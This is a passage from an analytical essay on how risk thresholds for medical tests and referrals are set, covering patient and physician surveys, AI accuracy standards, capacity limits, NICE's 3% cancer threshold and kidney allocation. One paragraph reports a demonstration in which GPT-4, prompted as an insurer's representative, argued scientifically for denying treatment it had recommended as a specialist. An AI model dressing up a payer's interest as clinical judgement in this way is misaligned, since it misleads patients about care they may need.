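The table's false-positive figures for polyps differ from the published ones, which contain a slip. The median acceptable fall in specificity for both groups together was 15 percentage points, which Boone and colleagues convert to 6 extra false positives per extra true positive. They take 15% of all 5,000 people screened, or 750, and divide by the 125 extra people whose polyps the scan finds. But only the 3,750 people without polyps can have false positives, so the fall produces about 560, and the ratio is 4.5. The same slip hardly matters for cancer, because 4,990 of the 5,000 don't have it. The paper also gives 55 and 15 as the false positives that patients and professionals would accept per polyp, but these are the acceptable falls in specificity, in percentage points.

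For cancer, the patients' median is at the top of the scale. The worst test on offer produced 4,250 extra false positives per extra cancer, so the median may reflect where the scale stopped more than what the median patient would accept. Among the patients, 27 of 72 (38%) refused to trade at all, preferring the enhanced scan however low its specificity fell, compared with 3 of the 50 professionals (6%). After a pilot, the researchers had expected some refusals and prepared extra slides stressing the harms, to show anyone who accepted the worst specificity. About a third of those who saw the slides for cancer then agreed to trade, and the analysis recorded these people at the top of the scale.

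Taken literally, the patients' answer has odd consequences. If one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, 4,250 extra colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found. The professionals' 1,250 would cause two or three. The standard scan also misses 15% of cancers, so someone whose scan is clear still has a cancer risk of about 0.03%. That is above the median patient's threshold of 0.024%, so if she meant her answer literally, she should want a colonoscopy even after a clear scan and might as well skip the scan. The professionals' threshold is higher than the remaining risk, so it doesn't imply this.

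Three quarters of the patients accepted at least 2,750 false positives per cancer, while three quarters of the professionals accepted no more than 2,250. Even without the patients who refused to trade, the median patient would still accept more than twice as many false positives as the median professional. The groups also differed in what they would pay for a scan that found 10% more cancers with no loss of specificity. Patients typically named £201 to £500 and professionals £101 to £200, although the patients' household incomes were about half as high. The two groups would pay about the same for better detection of polyps.

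The gap may not be entirely about values. The patients who refused to trade were older, poorer and less educated than the others, and Boone and colleagues mention earlier research in which some patients did not know that a false positive was possible. Professionals have seen colonoscopies go wrong, and they may also have been thinking of waiting lists, which the experiment did not mention. Informed patients might therefore answer somewhat more like professionals, but the experiment can't show how much more. The extra slides come closest to testing this, and two thirds of the people who saw them for cancer did not change their answers.

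### Choices that hardly change with risk

If people act on a threshold, more of them should want a test as the risk of disease rises. Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues (2014), in *Preferences for cancer investigation*, looked for this pattern among 3,469 people aged 40 or over at 26 general practices in England. Participants read up to three vignettes about colorectal, lung or pancreatic cancer and, for each one, said whether they would want to be tested. Each vignette described symptoms, the test, the likely treatment and the outlook, and gave the chance that the symptoms meant cancer as 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. For the first vignette, 88% said yes, and the level of risk made almost no difference.

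A companion paper, Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues (2016), in *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, gives the share who chose each test:

| Risk of cancer | Colorectal (colonoscopy) | Lung (chest X-ray) | Pancreas (ultrasound, then CT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 92% | 90% |
| 2% | 85% | 93% | 91% |
| 5% | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 89% | 92% | 91% |

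Demand clearly rose with risk only for colonoscopy, the most unpleasant of the tests. Banks and colleagues conclude that people want tests at risks well below those in British guidelines. That would explain the flat columns, because if nearly everyone's threshold is below 1%, all four risks lie above it and nearly everyone should say yes to each. But the columns would also be flat if people ignored the number and decided they would always rather know. A vignette with a risk of one in 10,000 might have distinguished the two explanations, but the survey did not include one.

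In the second part of the companion paper, Hollinghurst and colleagues asked people who wanted a test how much they would pay for it, hoping that the payments would reveal a threshold that the yes-or-no answers hid. Suppose a woman has a threshold below 1%. The benefit of the test to her depends on the chance that she has cancer, so it should be worth at least ten times as much to her at a risk of 10% as at 1%. The average offer rose only from £312 to £377. The payment scale could not have recorded a tenfold rise, since its top band started just above £700, and budgets limit what people offer. But for colonoscopy the average did not rise at all, with offers of £380 at a risk of 1% and £367 at 10%. Hollinghurst and colleagues report that the payments did not reveal the threshold.

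The answers on pancreatic cancer are the hardest to reconcile with a threshold. Participants read in the vignette that early detection does not necessarily improve survival, and about nine in ten still wanted the test. Under the formula, a test with little medical benefit should have a high threshold. People seem to have valued something the formula leaves out, perhaps reassurance or time to prepare. Someone who values a clear result in itself does not see the test as harmful if she turns out to be healthy, so she has no threshold.

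People can also be very sensitive to small numbers when a question states them. Von Wagner, Verstraete and colleagues (2020), in *Public preferences for using quantitative faecal immunochemical test versus colonoscopy*, asked 1,057 adults in England aged 40 to 59 to imagine having symptoms that would justify an urgent referral, and to choose between a colonoscopy, which missed 1% of cancers, and an at-home stool test. The researchers used a staircase, a short form of discrete choice that changes one number step by step, in this case the share of cancers the stool test missed. When the stool test missed 1%, 70% of participants preferred it. That share fell to 40% when the test missed 2%, and to 7% when it missed 10%.

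That second percentage point adds little risk for any one person. Rectal bleeding, one of the imagined symptoms, means cancer in about 3 or 4 cases out of 100, so missing another 1% of cancers adds about one chance in 3,000 that a given patient has a cancer and the test misses it. The paper puts the risk of perforation from colonoscopy between 0.03% and 0.7%, which ranges from about the same as the extra risk of a miss to about 20 times larger. A missed cancer may well be worse than a perforation, but many participants probably reacted to the doubling of the miss rate without working out what it meant for them. When asked which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the biggest risk, 44% answered wrongly, and those who did tended to switch to colonoscopy sooner.

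Another 14% wanted neither test, even when both missed only 1% of cancers. Only 16% chose colonoscopy when the two tests were equally accurate, while more than 80% of the people in the general practices would have had one when the alternative was no test. The surveys differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that willingness to accept an unneeded colonoscopy depends heavily on the alternatives.

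### Minimum standards for an AI

Surveys about AI usually ask how accurate it must be, not how people would trade one type of error for the other. According to the introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026), developers largely set the performance targets for these systems, and it is often unknown how far they take users' preferences into account. The study sent its survey to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults in Sweden, whereas earlier surveys had often relied on online panels. The response rates were 45% for physicians and 31% for the other adults.

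The questionnaire had three vignettes: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an ECG. Each gave the accuracy of current human practice and asked for the largest number of cases that an AI should be allowed to miss and the largest number that it should be allowed to refer needlessly. For chest pain, these were the results:

| | Nurse | Minimum for AI, physicians | Minimum for AI, public |
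|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred, out of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Non-emergencies referred, out of 100 | 66 | 50 | 50 |

The pattern was similar for sore throats and ECGs, and both groups again wanted the AI to do better than people do now. The public wanted no missed emergencies, much like the patients in the bowel screening experiment who refused to trade. University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* quotes Arvidsson's remark that it is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease by having it call everyone sick, but that such a system is useless.

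The two minimums don't give a cost ratio, because respondents never had to accept more of one error to get less of the other. Compared with the nurse, they asked for fewer misses and fewer needless referrals. A respondent who would accept five false alarms per emergency and one who would accept 500 could both give minimums of 95 and 50. Even if respondents had said how much specificity they would trade for sensitivity, converting their answers into false positives per true positive would require the prevalence.

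Minimums can also rule out the better tool. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients with chest pain have an emergency. An AI with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 90% would find 94 of the emergencies and refer 90 other people needlessly, but it fails the physicians' standard. An AI with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50% passes, though it would find only one more emergency and refer 450 people needlessly. A physician would prefer the second AI only if they thought finding one more emergency was worth 360 more needless referrals, and nobody asked the physicians about that trade-off.

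People also judge an error partly by who makes it. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports an informal 2022 poll of 44 staff, including secretaries, at a Danish radiology department. For X-rays for arthritis of the knee, they would on average accept errors in 11.3% of reports by humans and 6.8% of reports by AI. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* found that 30.3% of Australian dermatologists wanted an AI to match the error rate of the best dermatologist before anyone used it for diagnostic support. Standards like these may reflect trust, or worry about responsibility. Using them as costs in the threshold formula would be a mistake, because a wrong report does the patient no more harm when a machine wrote it.

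### Thresholds inferred from what doctors do

Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, used both direct questions and inference from behaviour to study when hospital doctors should give blood thinners to prevent clots. They surveyed 214 physicians and analysed the records of 47,889 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals, using a model that predicts each patient's risk of a clot. They also took two thresholds from an economic model of the same decision.

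| Method | Threshold | Patients at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Most patients that doctors say they would treat to prevent one clot | 5.4% | under 4% |
| Risk at which half of patients received treatment | 1.25% | 26% |
| Treatment costs $100,000 per year of healthy life gained | 1.0% | 30% |
| Benefit exceeds harm, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% |

The doctors also answered a second direct question, about what risk they would call "high". The median answer was 5%, but this is only weak support for the first row because 5% is the midpoint of the 0% to 10% range the question offered. The median doctor would treat at most 50 patients to prevent one clot. Since treatment prevents 46% of clots, this corresponds to a risk of 4.3%, not the 5.4% published in the first row. Either figure is several times higher than the threshold inferred from the doctors' prescribing.

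The doctors' behaviour differed from their survey answers by more than even the 1.25% suggests. The hospitals gave preventive treatment to 61% of patients, though only 26% had a risk of 1.25% or more, so nearly half of the patients below that supposed threshold must have received it. At a typical risk of 0.7%, doctors have to treat about 310 patients to prevent one clot, six times the limit given by the median doctor. Mittman and colleagues point to decades of quality targets that favour treatment. The doctors may have been following hospital policy against their own judgement, or they may never have held the view they gave in the survey. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites earlier evidence that the thresholds clinicians estimate by intuition differ from those at which they treat.

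Prescribing records can give more than one threshold, depending on how the threshold is defined. Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, propose learning thresholds from such records so that a hospital can compare a new model's cut-off with current practice. Their example is statins for people with no history of heart disease. Doctors prescribed a statin to 22% of 4,705 patients at Stanford between 2009 and 2013. Patel and colleagues fitted a curve relating the chance of a prescription to the patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. The chance reached 50% at a risk of 23.0%, but it reached 22%, the overall prescription rate, at a risk of 3.6%.

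These figures correspond to cost ratios of about 3 and 27, though both come from the same doctors and the same prescriptions. As Patel and colleagues say, only the 50% point has a basis in decision theory, as the risk at which doctors seem indifferent. But it also depends on everything else that affects prescribing. If a third of patients refuse a daily pill because they dislike the idea, the risk at which half of all patients take one will be much higher than the risk at which their doctors would recommend it.

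The equations that supplied the risks came out only in 2013, so the doctors in this group could not have used them. Patel and colleagues see it as an advantage that the method works even for a model that nobody uses yet. But this means the result describes how prescribing lines up with a model, not a threshold that any doctor had in mind. In a later group of 23,291 patients, the two thresholds were 23.7% and 3.9%, almost unchanged despite the new equations. Doctors' values may have been stable, or doctors may have ignored the equations. A threshold learned this way can also go out of date. According to Epic Research's *New 2026 hyperlipidemia guideline expand treatment eligibility*, the American guideline of March 2026 retired the equations and lowered the risk at which doctors should consider a statin from 7.5% to 3%.

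Doctors with the same values can also behave differently because some are better at diagnosis. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separate skill from values using data on 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist reads an X-ray there depends largely on who is on duty, so they all see a similar mix of patients. A radiologist at the 90th percentile for how often they diagnose pneumonia does so in 12.3% of patients, compared with 8.9% for one at the 10th percentile. Radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more, whereas they would have missed fewer if all were equally skilled and differed only in caution.

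To explain this, they model radiologists as receiving a noisy signal of the patient's true condition, with more noise for the less skilled, and choosing a cut-off based on that noise and on how bad they consider each error. The model estimates that the average radiologist treats a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as a false diagnosis, which corresponds to a threshold probability of 13%. From the 10th to the 90th percentile of radiologists, the ratio rises only from 5.60 to 7.91, and the threshold falls from 15% to 11%. Differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. Because a miss is worse than a false alarm, a less skilled radiologist does well to diagnose more patients. Anyone who inferred her values from her diagnosis rate alone would mistake her lower skill for a stronger aversion to missing cases.

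The 6.71 has weaknesses as a measurement. The data do not show false positives, since after a course of antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had pneumonia. They show a miss only if a patient who went home undiagnosed came back with pneumonia within ten days. The rest comes from the model, so the cost estimate depends on the model's assumptions about the blur. The finding that skill varies does not depend on those assumptions in the same way, because it follows from the rates of diagnosis and missed cases. This variation is enough to undermine thresholds learned from records without allowing for skill, including the one for statins. If doctors judge risk poorly, their prescribing rises only slowly with the calculated risk, and the risk at which they treat half of their patients can be far from the threshold they are trying to apply.

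### Stated values and later decisions

Doctors' choices respond to benefits and harms in the direction the threshold formula predicts. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 doctors cases of possible pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and of leukaemia that might return. They varied the benefits and harms of treatment while the chance of an embolism stayed at 50%. In the standard embolism case, 98% of the doctors would treat. When the harms were larger relative to the benefits, 39% would. For leukaemia, the share was 66% in the standard case, 20% when the harms were relatively larger and 88% when they were relatively smaller.

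The formula did less well at predicting the point at which doctors would stop treating. In the embolism case with larger harms, a 50% chance of embolism was still above the calculated threshold, but 61% of the doctors declined to treat. The instructions had explained the rule and given the calculated threshold for the standard case, and most of the doctors said they knew the principles of decision analysis. Djulbegovic and colleagues therefore tried a threshold based on regret. Each doctor used one slider to rate how much they would regret failing to treat a sick patient, and another to rate how much they would regret treating a healthy one. The ratio of the two ratings replaced the cost ratio. The regret threshold predicted 76% of decisions in the larger-harms case, compared with 39% for the standard formula.

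A third model, which combined regret with calculated benefits and harms, fitted best over all the cases. It had an advantage because each doctor's own answers determined how much weight regret received, but it did not fit best in every case. In the embolism case with smaller harms, the standard formula predicted all 41 doctors' decisions and the combined model only 30. The differences between doctors matter more for anyone who wants to encode a threshold. In the standard embolism case, the doctors all read about the same patient, but their ratios of regrets ranged from 0.75 to 49.5, equivalent to thresholds of 57% and 2%. The median ratio was 3.2, a threshold of 24%.

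*Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such answers predict doctors' decisions when they have an algorithm's estimate in front of them. The researchers showed 200 British general practitioners nine patients with possible colorectal cancer. The GPs rated how likely they were to refer each patient, then saw an algorithm's estimate of the patient's risk, from 1% to 40%, and could change their rating. After the last patient, they answered general questions about their values.

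In answer to one question, GPs said how many referrals without cancer they would accept for one cancer diagnosis. The median was 33, close to the 32 implied by the 3% risk at which English guidance recommends referral, and some GPs may have been repeating the guidance. But 17% answered 90 or more on a scale that ended at 100, and other answers clustered at 20 and 50. GPs also rated separately, from 0 to 100, how bad it is to miss a patient with cancer and how bad it is to refer a patient needlessly. The median GP rated a miss 65 points worse.

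The difference between these ratings predicted how readily a GP had referred the nine patients, although the effect was small. A GP with the median difference was about a quarter of a step more likely to refer, on a five-step scale, than one who rated the errors equally bad. The number of acceptable false alarms did not predict referrals, but the data were too weak to distinguish no effect from a small one. This makes it hard to set a threshold, because only the question about false alarms gives a cost ratio. The ratings that did predict referrals have no natural conversion into a threshold, since a 65-point difference does not show how many times worse one error is than the other. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that doctors decide by rough principles, such as that missing a cancer is the worst thing that can happen, and do not think in exact numbers.

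The GPs' values still influenced their referral decisions after they saw the algorithm's estimate. They left three quarters of their referral answers unchanged, and the changes they made were more often away from referral than towards it. The benefits that a GP saw in referral, above all for the patient, predicted decisions about as well after the estimate as before it. Two GPs who see the same 5% risk can therefore still be expected to disagree about whether to refer.

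There is some evidence that doctors have a lasting inclination to act or to wait, and it seems likely to carry over from one cancer to another. In two earlier studies by the same group, about a year apart, 165 GPs judged patients with possible colorectal cancer and patients with possible cancer of the upper digestive tract. How well they distinguished between patients in one study did not predict how well they did so in the other, but those who referred readily in one tended to do so in the other. The numbers that people attach to this inclination are much less reliable. They depend on the range of answers offered, such as whether it puts the middle at 5% or ends at 4,250, and on whether the question mentions the alternatives.

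Elicitation can therefore reliably rank people from more to less cautious, and show that patients as a group accept more false alarms than professionals when cancer is at stake, but it can't yet reliably establish whether a patient's threshold is 2% or 6%. This would be enough for some tools, because a small difference between a patient's threshold and the cut-off does her little harm. Where the exact number matters, a clinician could check it by asking the patient about one of its consequences. For example, a woman who says she would accept 4,250 false alarms to find one more bowel cancer should want a colonoscopy after a clear scan. If she turns it down, her answer didn't reflect her actual threshold.

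## What institutions add to the trade-off

People who answer surveys about thresholds usually think of a single patient. When a hospital refers that patient, it also uses an appointment that someone else could have had, and it either pays for the appointment or earns money from it. Some of these effects are good reasons to move the threshold, while others matter only to the institution.

### Six costs and who bears them

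A useful test of an institution's reason is whether a patient could accept it before knowing whether she would be turned away or benefit.

| Cost | Who bears it | Usual effect on the cut-off | Could the patient accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few scanners, beds or staff | Patients just below the cut-off | Raises it | Yes, if the shortage is real and the same rule applies to everyone |
| Harm to others who wait | Other patients, some of them sicker | Raises it | Yes |
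| Alert fatigue | Staff, then patients whose alerts staff ignore | Raises it | Yes, since she could be one of those patients |
| Money | Taxpayers or members of an insurance plan | Raises it | Yes, if the savings pay for other people's care |
| Liability | The hospital and its doctors | Probably lowers it | No |
| Revenue | Whoever pays for or undergoes the extra tests, or goes without care | Lowers it for a hospital that charges per test, raises it for an insurer | No |

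Delayed admission to intensive care can be dangerous. Relias Media's *ICU Capacity Strain* describes a French study of patients whose admission was delayed because the unit was full. Their odds of dying within 60 days were 1.83 times those of patients admitted immediately, though the confidence interval was wide (1.03 to 3.26). A full unit may also harm patients who already have a bed. In another study, patients who left the unit when it was full had a 56% higher risk of readmission or unexpected death within a week.

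Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to ignore alerts when most of them are false. It reduces how many cases staff catch with a tool, so it matters even to a patient who cares only about missed disease. Suppose a tool flags 95 of 100 emergencies at a low cut-off, but staff act on only 80% of its alerts, so they catch 76. If the tool flags 90 at a higher cut-off and staff act on 95% of its alerts, they catch about 86. The patient should prefer the higher cut-off, provided that the hospital has measured how staff respond.

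Money is harder to judge. Wynants and colleagues say an analysis should count costs to society, including working time lost to illness, and someone must then decide how much money a gain in health is worth. In the Cleveland Clinic study of blood thinners, putting a price on a year of healthy life more than tripled the threshold. A patient could accept the higher threshold if the same price applied to everyone and the savings bought more health elsewhere.

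Liability and revenue have no such justification. A patient can probably sue more easily over a missed cancer than over an unneeded scan, so a cautious hospital has a reason to scan too many people. This protects the hospital legally but exposes patients to unneeded scans and whatever follows from them.

### How scarcity sets a threshold

Suppose a clinic and its patients agree that finding one more cancer is worth nine false positives, which gives a threshold of 10%. In one month 100 patients have a risk above 10%, but the clinic can see only 40. It sees the 40 at highest risk, and the lowest risk among them is 25%. The cut-off has risen to 25%, the threshold that would follow if finding one more cancer were worth only three false positives, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad either error is.

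The 60 patients whom the clinic turns away are worse off by their own standards. If their average risk is 16%, about ten of them have cancer. By the formula for a mismatched cut-off, their loss is 60 × (0.16 − 0.10)/0.90, which is equivalent to missing four cancers without avoiding any false positives. The same formula gives the value of one more appointment. For a patient with a risk of 25%, it is (0.25 − 0.10)/0.90, or a sixth of a found cancer, and the clinic should add an appointment if the resources needed are worth less than that. The shortage in effect subtracts this amount from the benefit of every referral. Because it does so whether or not the patient has cancer, it is misleading to read the new cut-off as a judgement that false positives have become worse.

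A threshold derived from capacity moves with demand, unlike one derived from values, so a patient with a risk of 20% might get an appointment in a quiet month and not in a busy one. If the clinic had room for 150 patients, it still should not refer anyone whose risk is below 10%, because for those patients a referral does more harm than good even when it takes no appointment from anyone else. The clinic should therefore use whichever threshold is higher. A model only has to rank patients correctly to find the 40 at highest risk, but it has to be well calibrated to find everyone above 10%.

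Doctors raise their thresholds for admitting patients to intensive care when beds run short. *Association of a novel index of hospital capacity strain* examined patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure. Their chance of going to intensive care was 47.2% when the hospital was under least strain and 12.1% when it was under most, though the patients hardly differed. A researcher who inferred doctors' values from these admissions would conclude that the values changed with the number of free beds.

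The usual calculation of net benefit assumes that a hospital can act on every flag. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit a hospital can achieve with the resources it has "realized net benefit". They give the example of a hypothetical model for admission to an intensive care unit with three available beds. Once the beds are full, further correct flags add no benefit. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it recovers some of the lost benefit, but false positives then carry a higher penalty. In effect, the hospital has one threshold while ordinary beds last and a higher one for converted beds. A hospital can calculate realized net benefit before it starts using the model.

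Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, simulated limits on staff time at Stanford Hospital. Their model predicts which newly admitted patients are likely to die within a year, so that staff can offer them a conversation about the care they would want. The service admits about nine patients a day. If staff had time for one conversation a day, the service would achieve just under half of the benefit possible without limits, and with time for five it would achieve nearly all of it.

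Jung and colleagues then combined a limit of three conversations a day, an average of two days to complete each one, and refusal by a tenth of patients. The benefit fell to 66% of the maximum. An outpatient service that completed half of the missed conversations raised it to 76%, and helped more than adding one inpatient conversation a day, whatever the starting daily limit. When capacity is scarce, a hospital may therefore have a better option than raising the cut-off. The simulation probably understates the problem because its limit applied only to conversations with patients who needed one. In a real hospital, unneeded conversations would also take up staff time.

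This simulation measured benefit in money. A needed conversation saved $8,472 in health spending over the six months after discharge, and an unneeded one cost $3,324, which implies a threshold of 28%. That threshold does not account for how much patients value the conversation. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the real aim is care that fits patients' wishes, which spending does not capture.

### England's 3% threshold for cancer referral

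Since 2015, guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has recommended urgent referral or investigation for most adults whose symptoms carry at least a 3% risk of cancer. The previous guideline used a range of risks, few of them below 5%. The expert group convened by NICE believed a lower threshold would improve diagnosis, and chose 3% after considering the financial and clinical costs of referring more people. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 3% raises the implied cost ratio from 19 to 32.

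The group allowed exceptions to the 3% threshold. It made recommendations below that level for children and young people, without stating a figure, and it did not apply the threshold to tests that GPs can order routinely, such as chest X-rays. The second exception fits the threshold formula, because a false positive does less harm when the next step is quick and safe.

NICE did not derive the 3% threshold from a stated value for each error. Its *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* later called the approach consensus-based and pragmatic, and said stakeholders had found it broadly reasonable. One critic disagreed in the GPs' magazine Pulse, complaining in *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis* that the group gave no cogent argument for a 3% threshold based on simple combinations of symptoms.

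Soon after the guideline appeared, the head of Cancer Research UK suggested that the 3% referral threshold might still be too high, because the survey by Banks and colleagues had found that people wanted tests at lower risks. McCartney (2015), in *Early cancer diagnosis*, objected that the survey had not explained the side effects of a lower threshold, since referring more people at low risk could mean longer waits for people at higher risk. The survey had also left out the option of waiting to see how symptoms develop, which GPs use to tell the two groups apart. Danczak (2018), in *Is "early cancer diagnosis" a meaningless concept?*, adds that nobody had asked the public about a cancer that was "97% unlikely", or whether they would still want referral at 3% if children or people with heart disease had to wait longer.

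McCartney is right that the survey shows only that people want a test for themselves, not that they want it at the expense of someone with a higher risk. But this objection doesn't favor a 3% threshold over 2% or 4%, and its strength depends on how many more people would join the queue. *The impact of changing risk thresholds* (Moore, Price and colleagues, 2021) estimated that number from the records of 150,921 patients aged 40 or over. One of the researchers, Willie Hamilton, had been clinical lead for the 2015 guideline and also co-wrote the survey.

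| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Eligible per 100,000 people a year | Increase over 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 5,682 | |
| 2% | 49 | 6,156 | 8% |
| 1% | 99 | 12,932 | 128% |

(Moore and colleagues give the last increase as 136%, but their starting figure omits some patients.) At these rates, a 2% threshold would add about 130,000 referrals a year among the 27.5 million people of that age in England, and between 2,600 and 3,900 of the additional patients would have cancer. A further cut to 1% would add almost 1.9 million referrals, roughly as many as all the urgent cancer appointments in England in 2016–17. McCartney's worry about waiting is therefore a strong objection to a 1% threshold but a weak one to 2%. The true increases may be somewhat larger, because GPs do not code every symptom. The burden would also be uneven. At 1%, about 24 times as many people would qualify for investigation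 of possible stomach or oesophageal cancer, and GPs have no simple test to reduce the number who need an endoscopy.

The 3% threshold is a default that applies when nobody has stated a preference. The guideline lets GPs depart from it after considering the whole patient, ideally in a shared decision. In 2016–17, GPs made 4,601 urgent referrals per 100,000 people for the cancers in the study, about a fifth fewer than the guideline would have allowed.

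### A stated cost ratio for donor kidneys

Some trade-offs cannot come from one patient's values, because the two errors harm different people. In the United States, organisations that recover kidneys from deceased donors offer each one to patients in order of priority. The kidney deteriorates while patients' doctors turn it down, and nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reach a patient. An organisation can depart from the order to place a difficult kidney quickly, but this passes over patients with higher priority. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system to recommend when to depart from the order.

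Their models estimate the probability that a kidney will find a taker within the first 100 offers. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order costs 1, and taking an easily placed kidney out of it costs β. The kidney should stay in the normal order if its probability of early acceptance is at least 1/(1 + β). The equivalent of the cost ratio is 1/β, the number of easily placed kidneys that may leave the order needlessly for each additional hard-to-place one that the system identifies. Pollack and colleagues report results for seven values of β:

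| β | Cost ratio (1/β) | Lowest probability of early acceptance at which a kidney stays in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 9 | 0.11 | 10% |

They chose 0.5 for the main analysis. At that value, their most accurate model identified 67% of the hard-to-place kidneys among those of better quality and would have sent 14% of the easily placed ones out of order.

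The system refers a kidney for individual review when its simpler models conflict or are too uncertain to determine which action is better. It has no such safeguard for disagreement about β. For one group of kidneys, the estimated probability of early acceptance is between 50% and 66%. The system recommends taking these kidneys out of order when β is 0.5, but the same estimate would be a reason to keep them in order if β were 2.

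Critics can use the grid to see how much depends on β, but not to determine which value is right. Pollack and colleagues leave the question of what value people would choose to later work. Only about 58% of the kidneys still unplaced after 100 offers are discarded, so if discarded kidneys are the only loss that matters, the 2 to 1 ratio treats each of them as about 3.4 times as bad as a needless departure from the order. Patients near the top of the list have reason to want a high β, while those further down have reason to want a low one. Earlier studies have also found socioeconomic disparities in who receives kidneys out of order, so a low β could favour some groups over others.

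### For and against a uniform threshold

Equal treatment is one argument for a common threshold. NICE observes that referral and testing for cancer vary considerably, and that differences between populations do not fully explain the variation. Without a shared rule, whether a patient gets a scan may depend on how cautious her doctor is.

Applying the same risk threshold to everyone can require different test cut-offs for different groups. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2026), a draft update, replaces a single cut-off for the blood marker CA125 with one that varies by age, from 35 units for women in their forties to 24 for women in their sixties. An institution's threshold is also uniform only within its jurisdiction. England's bowel screening programme has offered further tests at 120 micrograms of blood per gram of stool, and Parallel Parliament (2026) records a plan to lower this to 80, in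 line with Scotland and Wales. The rollout will take until March 2028, and until it reaches her area, a woman with a reading of 100 will not be offered the colonoscopy she would get in Scotland. Pulse's *NHS England to lower FIT test threshold triggering bowel cancer investigation* reports that the lower cut-off will mean 35% more screening colonoscopies and about 600 more cancers found early each year.

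The argument from scarcity is stronger. If each patient's own threshold decided who was seen, a very anxious patient with a risk of 5% could take an appointment from a calmer one with a risk of 25%. This justifies limiting the tests a patient can have, but not making her have more than she wants. A patient who declines a test frees an appointment, so fairness to others gives an institution no reason to overrule her. Where there is no shortage, fairness also gives little reason to refuse a patient who wants more tests, apart from the money the tests cost.

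A public body can also be held accountable for its threshold. When the Society of Radiographers asked how the CA125 proposals would affect waits for ultrasound, NICE replied in *Suspected Cancer* (2026), its published response to comments, that the new cut-offs could mean more scans for women over 50 and would need an estimated £2.4 million. It expected some of the extra scans to be offset because many GPs already order an ultrasound alongside the blood test. This accountability is to critics more than to voters; in *Bowel Cancer* (2026), a reply to a parliamentary question, health minister Ahmed said that NICE is independent and makes its own decisions about updating guidelines.

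However, a uniform threshold can hide rationing. If the clinic with 40 appointments tells the other 60 patients that they are "low risk", a woman among them with a 20% risk of cancer has no reason to look for care elsewhere, and the public cannot see that the clinic is 60 appointments short. The clinic could avoid this by publishing both the 10% threshold at which it would like to see patients and the 25% threshold at which it can. NICE's 3% threshold combines clinical reasons and resource limits in one figure, so nobody can tell from it what the threshold would be if money and staff were plentiful.

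The other danger is that an institution will present its own interest as a clinical judgement. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports a demonstration by Isaac Kohane, a professor at Harvard Medical School, using the case of a short boy who might take growth hormone. The language model GPT-4 recommended treatment when asked to answer as a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific-sounding case for refusal when asked to answer as an insurer's representative. Insurers already use AI in deciding which care to authorise, and a class action in 2023 accused UnitedHealthcare of denying claims with a flawed algorithm. Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in authorisations across the system could redirect billions of dollars.

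An insurer can reply that unneeded treatment raises everyone's premiums. Patients could accept that reason, but it holds only if the savings go back to members and the insurer publishes the threshold, so that members can judge what they are giving up. Hospitals have financial incentives too, and Kohane warns that those with thin margins may favour AI that improves billing or expands their most profitable specialties. Letting doctors decide at the bedside would not remove the financial incentive where they earn a fee for each procedure.

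## Arguments for and against the patient's own threshold

An institution can have good reasons to limit how many tests a patient gets, but those reasons don't determine whose view of the two errors should count when resources aren't scarce. The patient's view is the obvious candidate. The argument for using it starts with an older philosophical debate about whether scientists can avoid judging how bad different errors would be.

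### Reporting a risk without a recommendation

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

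Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is, and whoever has to act can combine that probability with how bad each possible mistake would be. On this view, a diagnostic tool should display only a probability, such as "4% risk of cancer". Its developer would not need to know whether the patient fears a missed cancer more than an operation.

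Rudner had anticipated this reply. Reporting a risk of 4% means accepting the hypothesis that the risk is 4%, and someone still has to decide when the evidence for that figure is good enough. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that researchers also make judgements about error earlier, when they classify their data. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, for example, pathologists disagreed about which slides of liver tissue showed tumours.

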